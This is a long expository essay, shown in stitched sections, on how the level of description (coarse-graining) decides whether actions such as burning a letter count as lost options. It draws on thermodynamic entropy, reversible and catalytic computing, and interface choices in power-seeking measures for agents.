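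Dividing by energy does not remove the dependence on resolution. Suppose a nudge in the two-direction example uses energy equal to its variance. As the nudges get weaker, the ratio rises toward 72 bits per unit of energy with stretching and 0.72 without. But the system without stretching also approaches 72 if its sensor is ten times finer, so the measure no longer distinguishes the two. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore require researchers to report the coarse-graining or noise model and hold it fixed across the systems they compare. They do not prescribe a value of ε, and they describe the resulting figures as relative to a benchmark rather than universal.

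## How coarse-graining brings irreversibility back

Suppose the letter's owner moves her cup to the other end of the desk and later puts it back. Lifting a 300-gram cup by 34 centimetres takes about one joule of work, which turns into heat when she sets it down. The cup is back where it started, but the air, the desk and the sugar in her muscles are in a new microstate, and she cannot restore the old one. A measure that requires exact return therefore counts moving the cup as irreversible, along with burning the letter, opening a window and breathing.

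At the finest level, a reachability measure can fail by giving every move the same score, so that it can't distinguish the cup from the letter. An outside agent with unlimited skill and time can undo every move, so the measure records no loss of options. For a person, who can't undo any move at this level, it records a total loss every time.

Grading how difficult it is to return to a state helps only if that state is a set of microstates. The article *hard to reverse decisions destroy option value* defines the reversibility of a decision to leave state A as the reciprocal of the direct cost of returning to A. This works well if A is "cup on the left of the desk", because returning takes only a moment's effort. If A is a single microstate, returning is too difficult for anyone to achieve with either the cup or the letter, so both decisions have a reversibility of practically zero.

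### Counting states across a border

When states are sets of microstates, a bijection on the microstates can produce one-way behaviour between the sets. Suppose a closed world has 1,010 microstates, with an agent alive in 10 and dead in 1,000, and the same bijection applies at each step. It maps five of the live microstates to dead ones and the other five to live ones. A bijection on a finite set leaves no microstate without a predecessor, so five dead microstates must map to the remaining five live ones. At each step, then, 50% of the live microstates lead to dead ones, but only 0.5% of the dead microstates lead to live ones.

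The same argument works for any two regions L and D that together make up a finite world. If they contain n_L and n_D states, and P is the fraction of a region's states that cross the border in one step, then equal numbers cross in each direction:

$$n_L\,P(L\to D) = n_D\,P(D\to L).$$

By Boltzmann's formula, the logarithm of a region's size is its entropy divided by k, so

$$\frac{P(D\to L)}{P(L\to D)} = \frac{n_L}{n_D} = e^{-(S_D-S_L)/k}.$$

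With three or more regions, the number of states moving from one region to another need not equal the number moving directly back, because states can return through other regions. A weaker result still holds for every bijection. L contains only n_L states, so at most a fraction n_L/n_D of the states that started in D can be in L at any given moment. Over T steps, the fraction that ever visits L is at most T·n_L/n_D.

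One joule of heat released at 300 kelvin raises the entropy by 1/300 of a joule per kelvin, or about 2.4 × 10^20 in units of k. The fraction of microstates that return is then at most e^(−2.4 × 10^20), a decimal point followed by about 10^20 zeros. Allowing one step for every Planck time since the Big Bang makes no practical difference, as with the gas that spread through its box. Maes (2026) gives a similar figure in *What is Nonequilibrium?* for an entropy increase of a thousandth of a joule per kelvin. So macrostates can be absorbing for every practical purpose even if no microstate is absorbing.

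The count must include only states that the system can reach. *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles* (Schindler, Strasberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a box of gas under gravity. More of its conceivable microstates have the gas spread evenly than gathered near the bottom. But the gas has a fixed energy, and in most microstates with that energy, it thins out exponentially with height.

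The sizes of the regions also limit only returns to a small region and do not show how soon a system will leave one. Maes compares transitions between regions to traffic between two rooms, which depends on the doors as well as the floor space. A letter in a dry drawer can last for centuries, even though the region for ash is vastly larger, because hardly any microstate of cool paper leads to a flame.

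Biophysicists disagree about how much one can infer about rates from entropy. In *Statistical physics of self-replication*, England derived a lower bound on the heat that a self-replicating system produces. The derivation uses local detailed balance, the general relation between how irreversible a microscopic process is and how much entropy it produces. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) accepts this relation but denies that dissipation limits how fast replicators grow and decay.

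### Acting without knowledge of the microstate

The border count describes what happens under one fixed law, whereas a measure of options describes what someone can bring about. In the BSPS's *TIME, AND TIME AGAIN*, Robertson draws this distinction for thermodynamics. Irreversibility is the spontaneous approach to equilibrium. Irrecoverability, which losing an option requires, is the impossibility of returning to a lower-entropy state without a compensating change in the surroundings.

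The count extends to an agent's actions only if the agent does not use knowledge of the microstate to choose them. Suppose an outside agent has 100 actions, each a bijection that swaps the ten live states with a different group of ten dead ones. If the world is in a dead state and the agent does not know which, a swap picked at random restores life 1% of the time. An agent that knows which group the state is in can always pick the right swap, but this requires log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information. An agent without that information could acquire it slowly by trying the swaps one after another and stopping when one works.

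Any fixed sequence of actions is a bijection, so it can bring back at most n_L of the dead states at a given moment. An agent that can respond in r different ways can bring back at most r times as many. For a return to be likely, r must be comparable to n_D/n_L, so the agent's choices must depend on about (S_D − S_L)/(k ln 2) bits of information about the microstate. For one joule at 300 kelvin, that is 3.5 × 10^20 bits. At a billion yes-or-no choices per second, each of them perfectly informed, the return would take about 11,000 years. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts single molecules, has this kind of knowledge, but a person who sees only a heap of ash has practically none of it.

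### Boltzmann's account and Gibbs's account

Physicists have two standard explanations for why entropy rises under reversible laws. Boltzmann's concerns a single system, which has one exact microstate at each moment. As the microstate changes, the system passes from one macrostate to another. Some macrostates are overwhelmingly larger than the rest, so nearly all starting microstates lead into them.

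Maes illustrates this with a toy model that the mathematician Mark Kac devised in the 1950s. In the model, 1,000 balls, each black or white, sit around a ring, and 100 of the 1,000 gaps between neighbouring balls contain markers. At every step, each ball moves one place clockwise and changes colour if it passes a marker. The rule is deterministic, and moving the balls anticlockwise under the same colour rule reverses it exactly.

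Let the macrostate be the number of black balls, and start with all of them black. For nearly all arrangements, the difference between the black and white shares is multiplied by about 0.8 at each step, as long as there are far fewer steps than balls. After ten steps the difference is about 0.11, and about 554 balls are black. The ring has moved from a macrostate with only one colouring to one with about 10^297, although its rule never merges two colourings.

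J. Willard Gibbs used a probability distribution over microstates. Its entropy never changes under the exact laws, by Liouville's theorem. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, explains that Gibbs compared the distribution to a drop of ink in a glass of water, which keeps its volume but stretches into ever thinner filaments until the whole glass looks pale blue. Gibbs divided phase space into small cells and averaged the distribution within each cell. The averaged distribution does spread out, and its entropy can increase.

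Observational entropy combines the two accounts. If a system is in macrostate x with probability p_x, and V_x is the size of that macrostate, then

$$S_{\text{obs}} = -\sum_x p_x \log p_x + \sum_x p_x \log V_x.$$

The first sum is the uncertainty about which macrostate the system is in, and the second is the average Boltzmann entropy. *Quantum stochastic thermodynamics of macroscopic systems* (2026) uses this split to separate the two sources of entropy production, and notes that the coarse-graining produces entropy even when the exact dynamics is Hamiltonian. Schindler and colleagues show that the total of the two sums equals Boltzmann's entropy when the macrostate is certain, and is never less than the exact entropy of the distribution.

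The world of 1,010 states shows how the numbers work. Suppose that the agent is alive and each of the ten live states is equally likely. The exact entropy and the observational entropy are both log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. After one step, five of the ten possible states are live and five are dead. They are still ten equally likely states, so the exact entropy is still 3.32 bits. But the observational entropy is now

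$$1 + \tfrac12\log_2 10 + \tfrac12\log_2 1000 = 7.64 \text{ bits}.$$

*Thermodynamic Irreversibility from Inaccessible Endogenous Quantum Histories* (2026) calls the difference of 4.32 bits the observational deficit. It equals the relative entropy between the exact distribution and the one that someone would infer from the macrostates alone. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here it measures the information about which five live states and which five dead states are possible. That information still exists in the world, but someone who can only tell live from dead has no access to it.

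### Reversal, recurrence and the past

Loschmidt's observation that every molecular motion could run backwards became an objection to Boltzmann. The objection is that if reversible laws allow black to turn grey, they equally allow grey to turn black, so they can't imply that entropy rises. Anyone can make grey turn black on Kac's ring by starting with all the balls black, then turning the ring clockwise for ten steps and anticlockwise for ten. Maes accepts that grey configurations that turn black exist and are easy to make, but replies that they are extraordinarily untypical. Of the roughly 10^297 colourings with 554 black balls, exactly one becomes all black after ten anticlockwise steps, and someone who fixes only the number of black balls and leaves the rest to chance will almost certainly not pick it.

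However, ignorance of the microstate is not quite enough to rule out a return, because a person can turn the ring back without knowing the colour of any ball. After ten clockwise steps, the ring is not in a random grey configuration but in one that ten anticlockwise steps will return to the starting state. The border count applies when the action has no special relation to the microscopic details. An agent can create such a relation by observing the details or by using a device that reverses the motion exactly. Physicists have come close to such a reversal with atomic nuclei in the spin-echo experiment, but nobody has done so with smoke.

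Ernst Zermelo used Poincaré's recurrence theorem to object that a system that eventually returns close to its starting state cannot gain entropy forever. Kac's ring is an example. After 1,000 steps, every ball has passed all 100 markers, an even number, and has its first colour back. The reply is that entropy increases over times much shorter than the recurrence time. Robertson notes that the approximation behind the irreversible equations of statistical mechanics is valid only for such times. For a room full of molecules, the recurrence time is far longer than any period of practical interest.

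Schindler and colleagues state a version of the second law that allows for both objections. Entropy has a maximum, so if its long-run average is close to that maximum, large dips must be rare. For instance, if the average shortfall is one bit, the entropy can be 100 bits or more below the maximum at most 1% of the time. After such a dip, it will very probably rise. Their bounds show that a timescale for reaching equilibrium exists, but finding its length requires knowing more about the particular system.

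Nagasawa, Kato and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the generic increase of observational entropy in isolated systems* that observational entropy never falls if the system starts in a state that the macroscopic description captures completely. Unless that state is uniform, almost every unitary evolution strictly raises the entropy. They also consider arbitrary starting states of 128 qubits (quantum bits), for which the maximum entropy is 128 bits. If each macrostate contains at least 2^90 of the 2^128 dimensions, the chance that a completely random evolution leaves the entropy at 124 bits or less is below 2^40 × e^(−2^44).

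Completely random evolution is not physically realistic. For a more realistic model based on short random circuits, the bound is much weaker, about one in 2,000. Neither model has to conserve energy, and a real room follows one particular law rather than a random one. Nagasawa and colleagues leave open whether similar bounds hold for specific physical systems. The theorems show that entropy typically rises under reversible evolution, but they don't prove that it does so for the letter.

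The typicality argument applies equally well to the past, which has awkward consequences. In the world of 1,010 states, five of the ten live states have dead predecessors, so someone who knows only that the agent is alive now should, by counting alone, give even odds that it was dead one step ago. The same reasoning implies that the letter on the desk is far more likely to have formed from smoke than to have been written with a pen.

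The usual remedy is the past hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. In Wallace's version, which Robertson discusses, the initial distribution must also be simple, meaning that one can specify it without describing it as the later state of some other distribution. This excludes an early universe whose molecules are already arranged to produce atypical behaviour later. Robertson acknowledges controversy over how to formulate the hypothesis and how much it explains. A measure of options concerns only the future, so it needs the present microstate to be typical only in how it will evolve. A simple, low-entropy beginning explains why assuming typicality can give correct results about the future but wrong ones about the past.

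### Is the loss real, or only our description of it?

The philosopher Michael Redhead called coarse-graining "one of the most deceitful artifices" he had met in theoretical physics. Robertson divides the complaints into two. One is that the asymmetry is an illusion, because the exact distribution never loses information and the entropy rises only because physicists repeatedly average the distribution over cells. The other is that the asymmetry is anthropocentric, because people choose the size of the cells and no law of physics fixes it. If either complaint is right, a measure of power based on macrostates would reflect the choices of whoever defined them rather than the agent's situation.

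Both complaints draw support from a common defence of coarse-graining, that our instruments cannot resolve the details anyway. Robertson rejects this defence. Limited precision is not enough to justify a grouping, because a grouping that matches what we can observe may not follow any usable law. It is also unnecessary, since physicists derive the equations for a gas without considering a microscope's resolution, and better microscopes would be unlikely to change those equations.

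Robertson's own justification is that a good coarse-graining leaves out details that make no difference to how the remaining variables evolve, so the dynamics of those variables is autonomous. On Kac's ring, the current number of black balls almost always determines the number at the next step, regardless of which balls are black. Robertson also imagines describing the people of Cambridge by their centre of mass. This coarse-graining is clear, but it is useless if the only way to predict the centre of mass is to follow every individual and average their positions again.

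Autonomy also gives a reason to reject the claim that irreversibility is an illusion created by coarse-graining. Entropy still rises if one follows the exact microstates throughout and groups them only at the end, so repeated coarse-graining cannot be the cause. On the ring, tracking the colour of every ball for ten steps and then counting gives the same mix of colours as tracking only the proportions. Te Vrugt (2021) adds that coarse-graining methods make very successful quantitative predictions of how systems approach equilibrium, which would be surprising if they described an artefact.

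Maes answers the charge of subjectivity in much the same way. People may choose the variables, but the consequences of the choice are objective. For example, the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends on the temperatures of its heat baths, not on their colour.

This defence shows convincingly that a coarse-graining can describe a real pattern in the world, but it doesn't single out one coarse-graining for every purpose. *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) uses three: one for a small system and its heat bath, one for the distribution of energy in space, and one for the energy of the whole system. The paper states that observational entropy depends on this choice, and that its increase reflects information lost to the macroscopic description, not microscopic irreversibility. An autonomous quantity may also be irrelevant to a particular purpose. The number of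 black balls follows its own law, but a player who has bet on the colour of ball 17 can't learn that colour from the number. Robertson grants that human interests and abilities affect which of the available patterns we find useful.

### Counting reachable macrostates

With a coarse-graining in hand, one can define reachability so that it ignores miracles. Let A and B be macrostates. Draw the starting microstate at random from A, and let the agent see only the current macrostate before each action. Write P_n(A→B) for the highest probability, over all the agent's policies, of visiting B within n steps. Then choose a threshold θ and count the macrostates that the agent can reach with at least that probability:

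$$N_{n,\theta}(A) = \#\{B : P_n(A\to B) \ge \theta\}.$$

In the letter example, the macrostates are "on the desk", "in the drawer" and "ash". From the desk or the drawer, the owner can reach any of the three almost with certainty. Burning a five-gram sheet of paper releases about 80 kilojoules, which raises the entropy of a room at 300 kelvin by about 2 × 10^25 in units of k. Her chance of getting the letter back from the ash is therefore practically zero. The numbers of macrostates she can reach from the desk, the drawer and the ash are 3, 3 and 1, the same as in the three-state graph with no arrow leading out of ash. POWER and relative reachability also match their values on that graph, as long as the discount rate keeps the horizon far shorter than the recurrence time.

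Without the threshold, any chance above zero would count as reaching a macrostate, and every macrostate, including the ash, would score 3. The threshold's exact value hardly matters here, since one in a trillion gives the same counts as 99%.

In a small world, whether an option counts as lost depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose a dead agent in the world of 1,010 states has an independent 0.5% chance of reviving at each step. "Alive" becomes reachable at the third step with a threshold of 1%, but only at the 139th with a threshold of 50%. Small systems therefore have no clear line between lost and recoverable options, though the line is very sharp for anything that releases a joule of heat.

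The macrostates must also be coarser than the ones physicists use for heat. If they recorded the heat in the room to the nearest joule, moving the cup and putting it back would end in a new macrostate, and the problem of exact return would reappear. "Cup on the left" and "cup on the right", with everything else unspecified, are about equally large, so their sizes don't prevent the owner from going back and forth until she runs out of food. A description can also be too coarse for some purposes. If the owner knows the letter by heart, she can write it out again after the fire, releasing a little more heat. A measure meant to reflect this ability needs separate macrostates for "ash, words remembered" and "ash, words forgotten".

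The table compares the counts for the letter at different levels of description. They differ from the counts for the ash only at an intermediate level.

| Description and agent | Letter on the desk | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Exact microstates, outside agent with unlimited skill and time | Every state in the class | Every state in the class |
| Exact microstates, human agent, with a threshold | 0 | 0 |
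| Desk, drawer and ash, human agent, with a threshold | 3 | 1 |
| One macrostate, "a room containing these atoms" | 1 | 1 |

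## What reversible computers show about lost options

A reversible computer can run out of useful operations even when its description lists every bit and merges no states. A machine that never erases anything can record a result only in memory that is already in a known state. What it can still compute therefore depends on how much of that memory is left.

Single logic gates already show this. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 if both are 1. The inputs 00, 01 and 10 all give 0, so the output doesn't determine the input, and the gate is logically irreversible. The Toffoli gate computes AND without merging any states. It takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1:

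$$(a,b,c) \mapsto (a,\ b,\ c \oplus ab).$$

Six of the eight rows in the Toffoli gate's truth table leave the bits unchanged, and the other two swap 110 and 111. Each output appears only once, so the gate is a bijection, and applying it a second time restores the original bits.

If c starts at 0, the third bit becomes a AND b. The next AND needs another bit known to be 0. The machine can also reset the used bit to 0 by repeating the gate, but only if a and b still have their earlier values or the machine can restore them.

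An ordinary computer resets the bit to 0, whatever it holds, which merges two states. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that this must release a minimum amount of heat. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2, or about 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules at 300 kelvin. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, adds that a slow erasure produces no net entropy if the bit is random, but wastes all this heat if the machine could have computed the bit from its other data. Repeating the gate would have cleared such a bit without releasing this heat.

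Living cells waste energy in this way. A cell makes RNA by copying DNA, and it could in principle dispose of the RNA with little energy loss by reversing the copying process against the DNA. Instead, enzymes break up the RNA without comparing it to anything. Bennett estimates that this wastes about 1.4kT per nucleotide, much less than the 20kT the cell used to add each nucleotide.

### Compute, copy, retrace

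A machine could avoid erasure by saving everything it would otherwise overwrite. Landauer pointed out that this only postpones the problem, since the machine must eventually erase the saved data to reuse the memory. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how to clear the data without erasing it, in three stages:

1. Run the computation, recording on a history tape whatever is needed to undo each step.
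2. Copy the answer onto a blank tape.
3. Run the first stage backward, which restores the input and clears the history.

Suppose the task is to halve 13 twice, rounding down each time. The machine gets 6 and then 3, and its history records the remainders 1 and 0. It copies the 3, then works backward, doubling 3 and adding 0 to get 6, then doubling 6 and adding 1 to get 13. It clears each remainder as it uses it, so only the 13 and the copied 3 are left. The machine has to keep the 13 because 12, 14 and 15 also lead to 3. If a program can compute the input from the answer, a longer version of the procedure clears the input too.

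The method multiplies the number of steps only by a small constant, but it stores a history record for every step. A program that runs for a million steps in 100 memory cells would need about a million extra cells. Bennett reduced this by dividing the computation into segments and clearing the history after each one. For a program with n steps and s cells, the temporary storage falls to about 2√(ns) cells, or 20,000 here.

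### The pebble game

Bennett later divided the segments into smaller segments, and so on. Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games*, analyse this scheme as a game played with a limited supply of markers on a row of positions. Each position stands for a stage of the computation, and a marker on it stands for a checkpoint, a complete copy of the machine's state at that stage. Position 0 is the input and always has a marker of its own. The player may place or remove a marker only if the previous position is marked, because the machine needs the previous checkpoint to compute the next one or to cancel it.

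Two markers are enough to reach position 3:

| Move | Marked positions | Free markers |
|---|---|---|
| Place a marker on 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Place a marker on 2 | 1, 2 | 0 |
| Remove the marker from 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Place a marker on 3 | 2, 3 | 0 |

Position 4 is out of reach because both markers are in use. The marker on 2 can't be removed while position 1 is empty, and removing the marker on 3 would leave position 4 without a marked predecessor.

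With three markers, the player can use two to reach position 3 and place the third on position 4. She then retraces her moves to recover the first two and uses them to get from 4 to 7. In general, k markers reach position 2^k − 1, so ten markers reach position 1,023. This takes 29,524 moves and leaves all ten markers on the board, at positions 512, 768, 896 and so on up to 1,023.

To prove that no strategy gets further, Li and colleagues consider how the player could clear the board, which she can always do by undoing her moves. With no free markers, she can remove only a marker directly after another one. With one free marker, the gap can be two positions, with two it can be four, and so on. The gaps therefore add up to at most

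$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{k-1} = 2^k - 1.$$

With two markers, there are five possible arrangements: an empty board, a marker on 1, markers on 1 and 2, a marker on 2, and markers on 2 and 3. The player can undo every move, so with unlimited time all five remain reachable. The number of reachable arrangements depends only on the number of markers. If the sensor reads only the furthest marked position, a player with k markers and enough time can produce any of the 2^k readings from 0 to 2^k − 1, so her empowerment is k bits. Losing one marker reduces her empowerment by one bit and roughly halves the furthest position she can mark, from 1,023 to 511 if she had ten markers.

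A machine can lose a checkpoint without any information being destroyed. Suppose something swaps the contents of a blank checkpoint with the record of a long series of coin tosses. The swap is a bijection, and the blank cells still exist elsewhere. But if the machine can't get them back, it has one fewer checkpoint, because it can't compute the coin tosses to cancel them. An agent in a reversible world loses options when its blank memory fills up with records it can no longer clear.

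Erasure can make up for missing markers. Without erasure, five markers can reach position 31, but Li and colleagues' method gets them to position 1,024 with at most 127 erasures. If each checkpoint holds a megabyte, Landauer's minimum energy for 127 erasures is about 3 × 10^(−12) joules. The machine can't leave the erasures until the end because it needs the freed space while it is running.

Extra time can also replace memory. Li and colleagues report that Lange, McKenzie and Tapp found a reversible method that needs only a constant multiple of the original program's memory but may take exponentially longer. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* combines this method with checkpoints, using it to get from one checkpoint to the next. So the value of blank memory depends on the time horizon, as does the value of a short way back.

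### Blank memory as fuel

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, and blank memory can supply it. In his 1982 review, Bennett calculates that a tape of N zeros can do NkT ln 2 of work as it becomes random. Suppose each bit is a molecule in a small box, with 0 meaning that the molecule is in the left half. A piston can enter the empty right half without resistance. The molecule then pushes the piston back out, drawing kT ln 2 of heat from the room and turning it into work. Afterwards the molecule could be in either half, so the bit is no longer blank.

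At 300 kelvin, supplying the one joule needed to lift the owner's cup would use up 3.5 × 10^20 blank bits, the capacity of about 44 million one-terabyte drives. Burning her letter dissipated as much free energy as 2.8 × 10^25 blank bits could supply. Conversely, an agent with fuel can use it to erase its memory. In the ideal limit, the conversion rate is kT ln 2 per bit in both directions.

Maxwell's demon runs into this limit. In Bennett's version, the demon finds out which half of a box a molecule is in, records the result and uses it to extract kT ln 2 of work. Each measurement can be reversible, but it fills one bit of memory. A demon that starts with a thousand blank bits can do this a thousand times. After that, it has to erase its records to continue, which takes at least as much work as it extracted.

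Memory that looks random can still be useful. The binary digits of pi seem random, but a reversible computer can calculate them and cancel them against the tape, leaving zeros. Bennett also considers seven identical tapes of coin tosses. Subtracting one copy from each of the others gives six blank tapes, but nothing is left to cancel the seventh. A tape may therefore be fuel for an agent that has a copy of it but useless to one that doesn't. An agent's options depend on which records it can reproduce as well as on how many zeros its memory contains.

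### Memory that is already full

Catalytic computing suggests that memory can still be useful when it is full of data the machine can't clear. A catalytic machine has a small blank memory and a much larger one full of arbitrary data. It may change the data while it works but must restore every bit before it stops. According to Quanta Magazine's *Catalytic Computing Taps the Full Power of a Full Hard Drive* (2025), Michal Koucký and Harry Buhrman tried to prove that the full memory was useless but couldn't. Buhrman, Cleve and colleagues (2014) showed in *Computing with a full memory* that it lets a machine with very little blank memory solve problems, such as computing determinants, that no known method could solve with the blank memory alone.

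This is possible with a method by Cook and Pyne, which *Frontier Space-Time Algorithms Using Only Full Memory* (Chmel, Dudeja and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. Suppose roads lead from s to a and b, and from each of those to t, and the machine has to count the routes from s to t. It assigns each place a number already in the full memory, say 5 for s, 2 for a, 7 for b and 1 for t.

1. It adds the number at s to those at a and b, which become 7 and 12. It then adds both of these to the number at t, which becomes 20.
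2. It notes the 20 in blank memory and undoes the additions.
3. It raises the number at s to 6 and repeats the additions. The number at t is now 22.
4. It undoes everything again. The difference, 22 − 20 = 2, is the number of routes.

The method works whatever the four numbers were, because they cancel in the subtraction. On large networks, the machine does the arithmetic modulo a prime to keep the numbers small. Chmel and colleagues adapted the idea to decide whether any route exists, in reasonable time and with less full memory than there are places on the map. Vinciguerra (2026) reports in *An Operator Approach to Register Programs for Catalytic Computing* that machines of this kind can also solve matching problems, such as pairing as many workers as possible with jobs they can do.

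Until recently, no one had ruled out that a cleverer program could do all this without the full memory. *Unconditional Separation between LL and CLL* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the first proof that full memory can add power. The proof uses the task of deciding whether the number of marks in a row, n, is a power of two. An ordinary machine needs blank memory on the order of log n, but a catalytic machine needs only about log log n, plus full memory of about log n. For a billion marks, log n is about 30 and log log n is about 5.

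The catalytic machine treats its full memory as a binary counter holding an unknown number. It adds n to the last digit, then to the last two, the last three and so on, dropping any carry beyond those digits. After each trial, it subtracts n again. When the leading digit of the group first changes, that digit's place value is the largest power of two that divides n. If n is 4 or 12, this is the third digit from the right, whose place value is 4.

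The machine then adds n to the same digits once more and counts the dropped carries. If n is a power of two, this count equals the original leading digit. Suppose the counter ends in 101, which is 5. Adding 4 gives 9 and drops one carry, which matches the leading 1, so 4 is a power of two. Adding 12 gives 17 and drops two carries, so 12 is not a power of two.

Bhardwaj's proof covers only this very small scale. No one has yet proved whether full memory helps a machine that already has blank memory on the order of log n.

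The amount of blank memory still limits how long a catalytic machine can run. Buhrman, Cleve and colleagues prove this with an argument much like the one for the choice register. With s blank bits and m full ones, the machine has 2^(s+m) configurations, ignoring the positions of its tape heads. Two runs that start with different data in the full memory never pass through the same configuration. If they did, they would end identically, and at least one would restore the wrong data. The 2^m runs therefore share 2^(s+m) configurations, so they average at most 2^s steps each. The full memory lets the machine do more with those steps but doesn't raise the limit on their average number.

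The 2014 paper also derived a limit on solving the logic problem SAT, but that result depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The limit on running time does not depend on the hypothesis.

A machine can use memory full of records it can't clear, but only as temporary workspace. It must restore the records when it finishes, so any answer it keeps must go into blank memory. Relaxing this requirement has the same effect as adding memory. Koucký, Mertz and Sami (2026), in *Understanding Robust Catalytic Computing*, cite a proof that being allowed to leave e errors in a full memory of c cells is equivalent to having about e log c extra blank bits. This makes sense because choosing which of a million cells to leave wrong can record about 20 bits.

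Buhrman, Folkertsma and colleagues (2025) show that a quantum computer with only one clean qubit can simulate a catalytic machine whose blank memory is on the order of log n. But these results concern computation, not energy. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) points out that the catalytic model leaves out the energy needed to restore the full memory.

### Billiard balls and Critters

Such claims can be tested in simple reversible worlds. Bennett's 1982 review describes one, the billiard-ball computer of Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, in which a ball stands for 1 and its absence for 0. The balls start at the same time and speed, and they bounce off each other and off fixed mirrors without losing energy. If two balls collide, each bounces onto a path that neither would have taken alone, so a ball on either of these paths means that both inputs were 1. These paths give the AND of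 the inputs, and the other paths preserve the rest of the information about them.

Bennett's example is a device that tests whether a five-bit number is prime. Its input is the number followed by 01. The number comes out unchanged, and the last two bits become 10 if the number is prime and stay 01 if it isn't. The 01 serves as blank memory because its value is known in advance, and testing another number requires another 01.

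In the billiard-ball computer, each collision between balls roughly doubles any error in their motion, so an initial error of one part in 10^15 makes the paths unpredictable after a few dozen collisions. Bennett writes that even with perfect balls and mirrors, the changing gravity of turbulent gas around nearby stars would randomise the motion within a few hundred collisions.

A cellular automaton avoids these errors because each cell is simply live or dead. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* recommends a grid version of the billiard-ball computer and another automaton called Critters. Critters divides its grid into blocks of two by two cells and applies the same rule to each:

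- If two cells are live, the block stays as it is.
- If none, one or all four are live, every cell switches between live and dead.
- If three are live, every cell switches and the block then turns by 180 degrees.

At the next step, the blocks shift by one cell diagonally, so that patterns can travel. The rule sends the 16 possible blocks to 16 different blocks, so each step is a bijection on the whole grid. A block with j live cells always becomes one with 4 − j, so the number of live cells is the same after every two steps. A pattern that copied itself would therefore have to collect live cells from its surroundings.

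An experimenter could build a calculating device in such a world, give it a memory of cells in a known arrangement, and surround it with random cells. She could then count the results it produces before debris fills the memory. The rule would never merge two states of the grid, but the number of different results the device could still produce should fall as its known cells run out.

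## Setting the level by what the agent senses, controls and wants

The wrong level of description can reverse what a measure favours, which is worse than making the measure flat. Suppose an agent has to move to one of four end states and stay there, and it is alive in three of them and dead in the fourth. If the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so death is best for 1 in 4 reward functions. Now suppose the modeller splits "dead" into 1,000 states that differ in how the remains lie, and gives the agent a separate route to each. A dead state is then best for 1,000 in 1,003 reward functions.

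If the modeller also split each live state into 1,000 versions, the figure would return to 1 in 4. But counting microstates would not split all the states equally, because the macrostates that things decay into contain vastly more microstates than the ones they decay from.

The figure of 1,000 in 1,003 assumes that the agent can choose which dead state it ends in and that its reward can differ between them. If chance decides the dead state, death is worth the average of 1,000 rewards, which is close to 1/2 for rewards uniform between 0 and 1. Death is then best only if all three live rewards are below about 1/2, which is true of 1 in 8 reward functions. If the agent can choose but its reward is the same in all the dead states, the figure is 1 in 4 again. The reward must be the same if it depends only on sensors that give the same readings in all the dead states. One could therefore reject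 the split into 1,000 dead states because of what the agent senses, controls or wants.

### What the agent can sense

Turner discusses a similar split in *MDPs are not subjective*. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends in a single state, but someone could insist that this state is secretly 5 googolplex different ones. Turner replies that whoever builds an agent gives it a state encoding, such as the possible game screens, and an action encoding, such as the signals it can send to the game, which together form its interface with the world. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees and does now, the interface and the real dynamics determine the whole model.

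The claim about the ghost is therefore about the encoding, and Turner calls it "both falsifiable and false". An input that could distinguish that many endings would need about 3.3 × 10^100 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Turner accepts that if an agent did have such an input, and rewards defined over it, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die immediately.

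A commenter named Adam objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the interface. Someone could give Pac-Man an interface with three states: the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after. Death and survival would then be one state each, and neither would offer more options. Adam still thought some models were better than others. A modeller wants enough states for the agent to perform well, which rules out the three-state game, and few enough to keep the model simple, which rules out ofer's log of past actions. Adam expected models near this balance to mostly agree about which actions seek power.

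Turner answered that no single architecture has to be right. To predict what future agents will do, we can list the interfaces people might build, decide which goals each agent would probably have, and apply the theorems to each case. Turner thought it plausible that the choice of interface would make little difference in practice, but did not claim this.

Turner's argument is convincing for an agent that already exists, because its interface is already fixed. Adam is right that someone still has to choose the interface of an agent that hasn't been built. The letter's owner already has her eyes and hands, but she doesn't meet Turner's condition, because what she sees when she opens a drawer depends on more than what she sees now. The closed drawer looks the same whether it contains the letter or ash. Her states must therefore include differences that she can't see yet but that the right actions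 would later reveal.

*The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) describes an agent's perspective by the set of events the agent can distinguish, which is part of the set an outside observer can distinguish. The paper proposes the agent's set as a definition of what the biologist Jakob von Uexküll called the Umwelt, the world as it is for a particular animal. Under some technical assumptions, one can simplify the dynamics of the world without changing the process inside the agent, which gives a minimal model of the world from the agent's perspective.

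Such a model can omit things that matter to others. If a robot's camera points permanently at a wall, the robot's model doesn't include the vase behind the robot, so breaking the vase removes no options from the model.

Better sensors can also bring back the problem of exact return. This would happen if the owner bought a thermometer that detected the joule of heat from moving her cup, even though she could still do everything she could do before.

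### What the agent can control

Wallace starts from the agent's operations. He treats thermodynamics as a control theory, a theory of which changes an outside agent can bring about, not of what systems do when left alone. The agent has a set of operations, such as moving a piston or bringing two bodies into contact. A coarse-graining J blurs a probability distribution ρ over microstates into Jρ, which has the same average energy and at least as much entropy. An operation C is compatible with J if blurring the initial state makes no difference to the blurred result:

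$$JCJ\rho = JC\rho.$$

Entropy at that level cannot fall under such an operation, because

$$S(JC\rho) = S(JCJ\rho) \ge S(CJ\rho) = S(J\rho).$$

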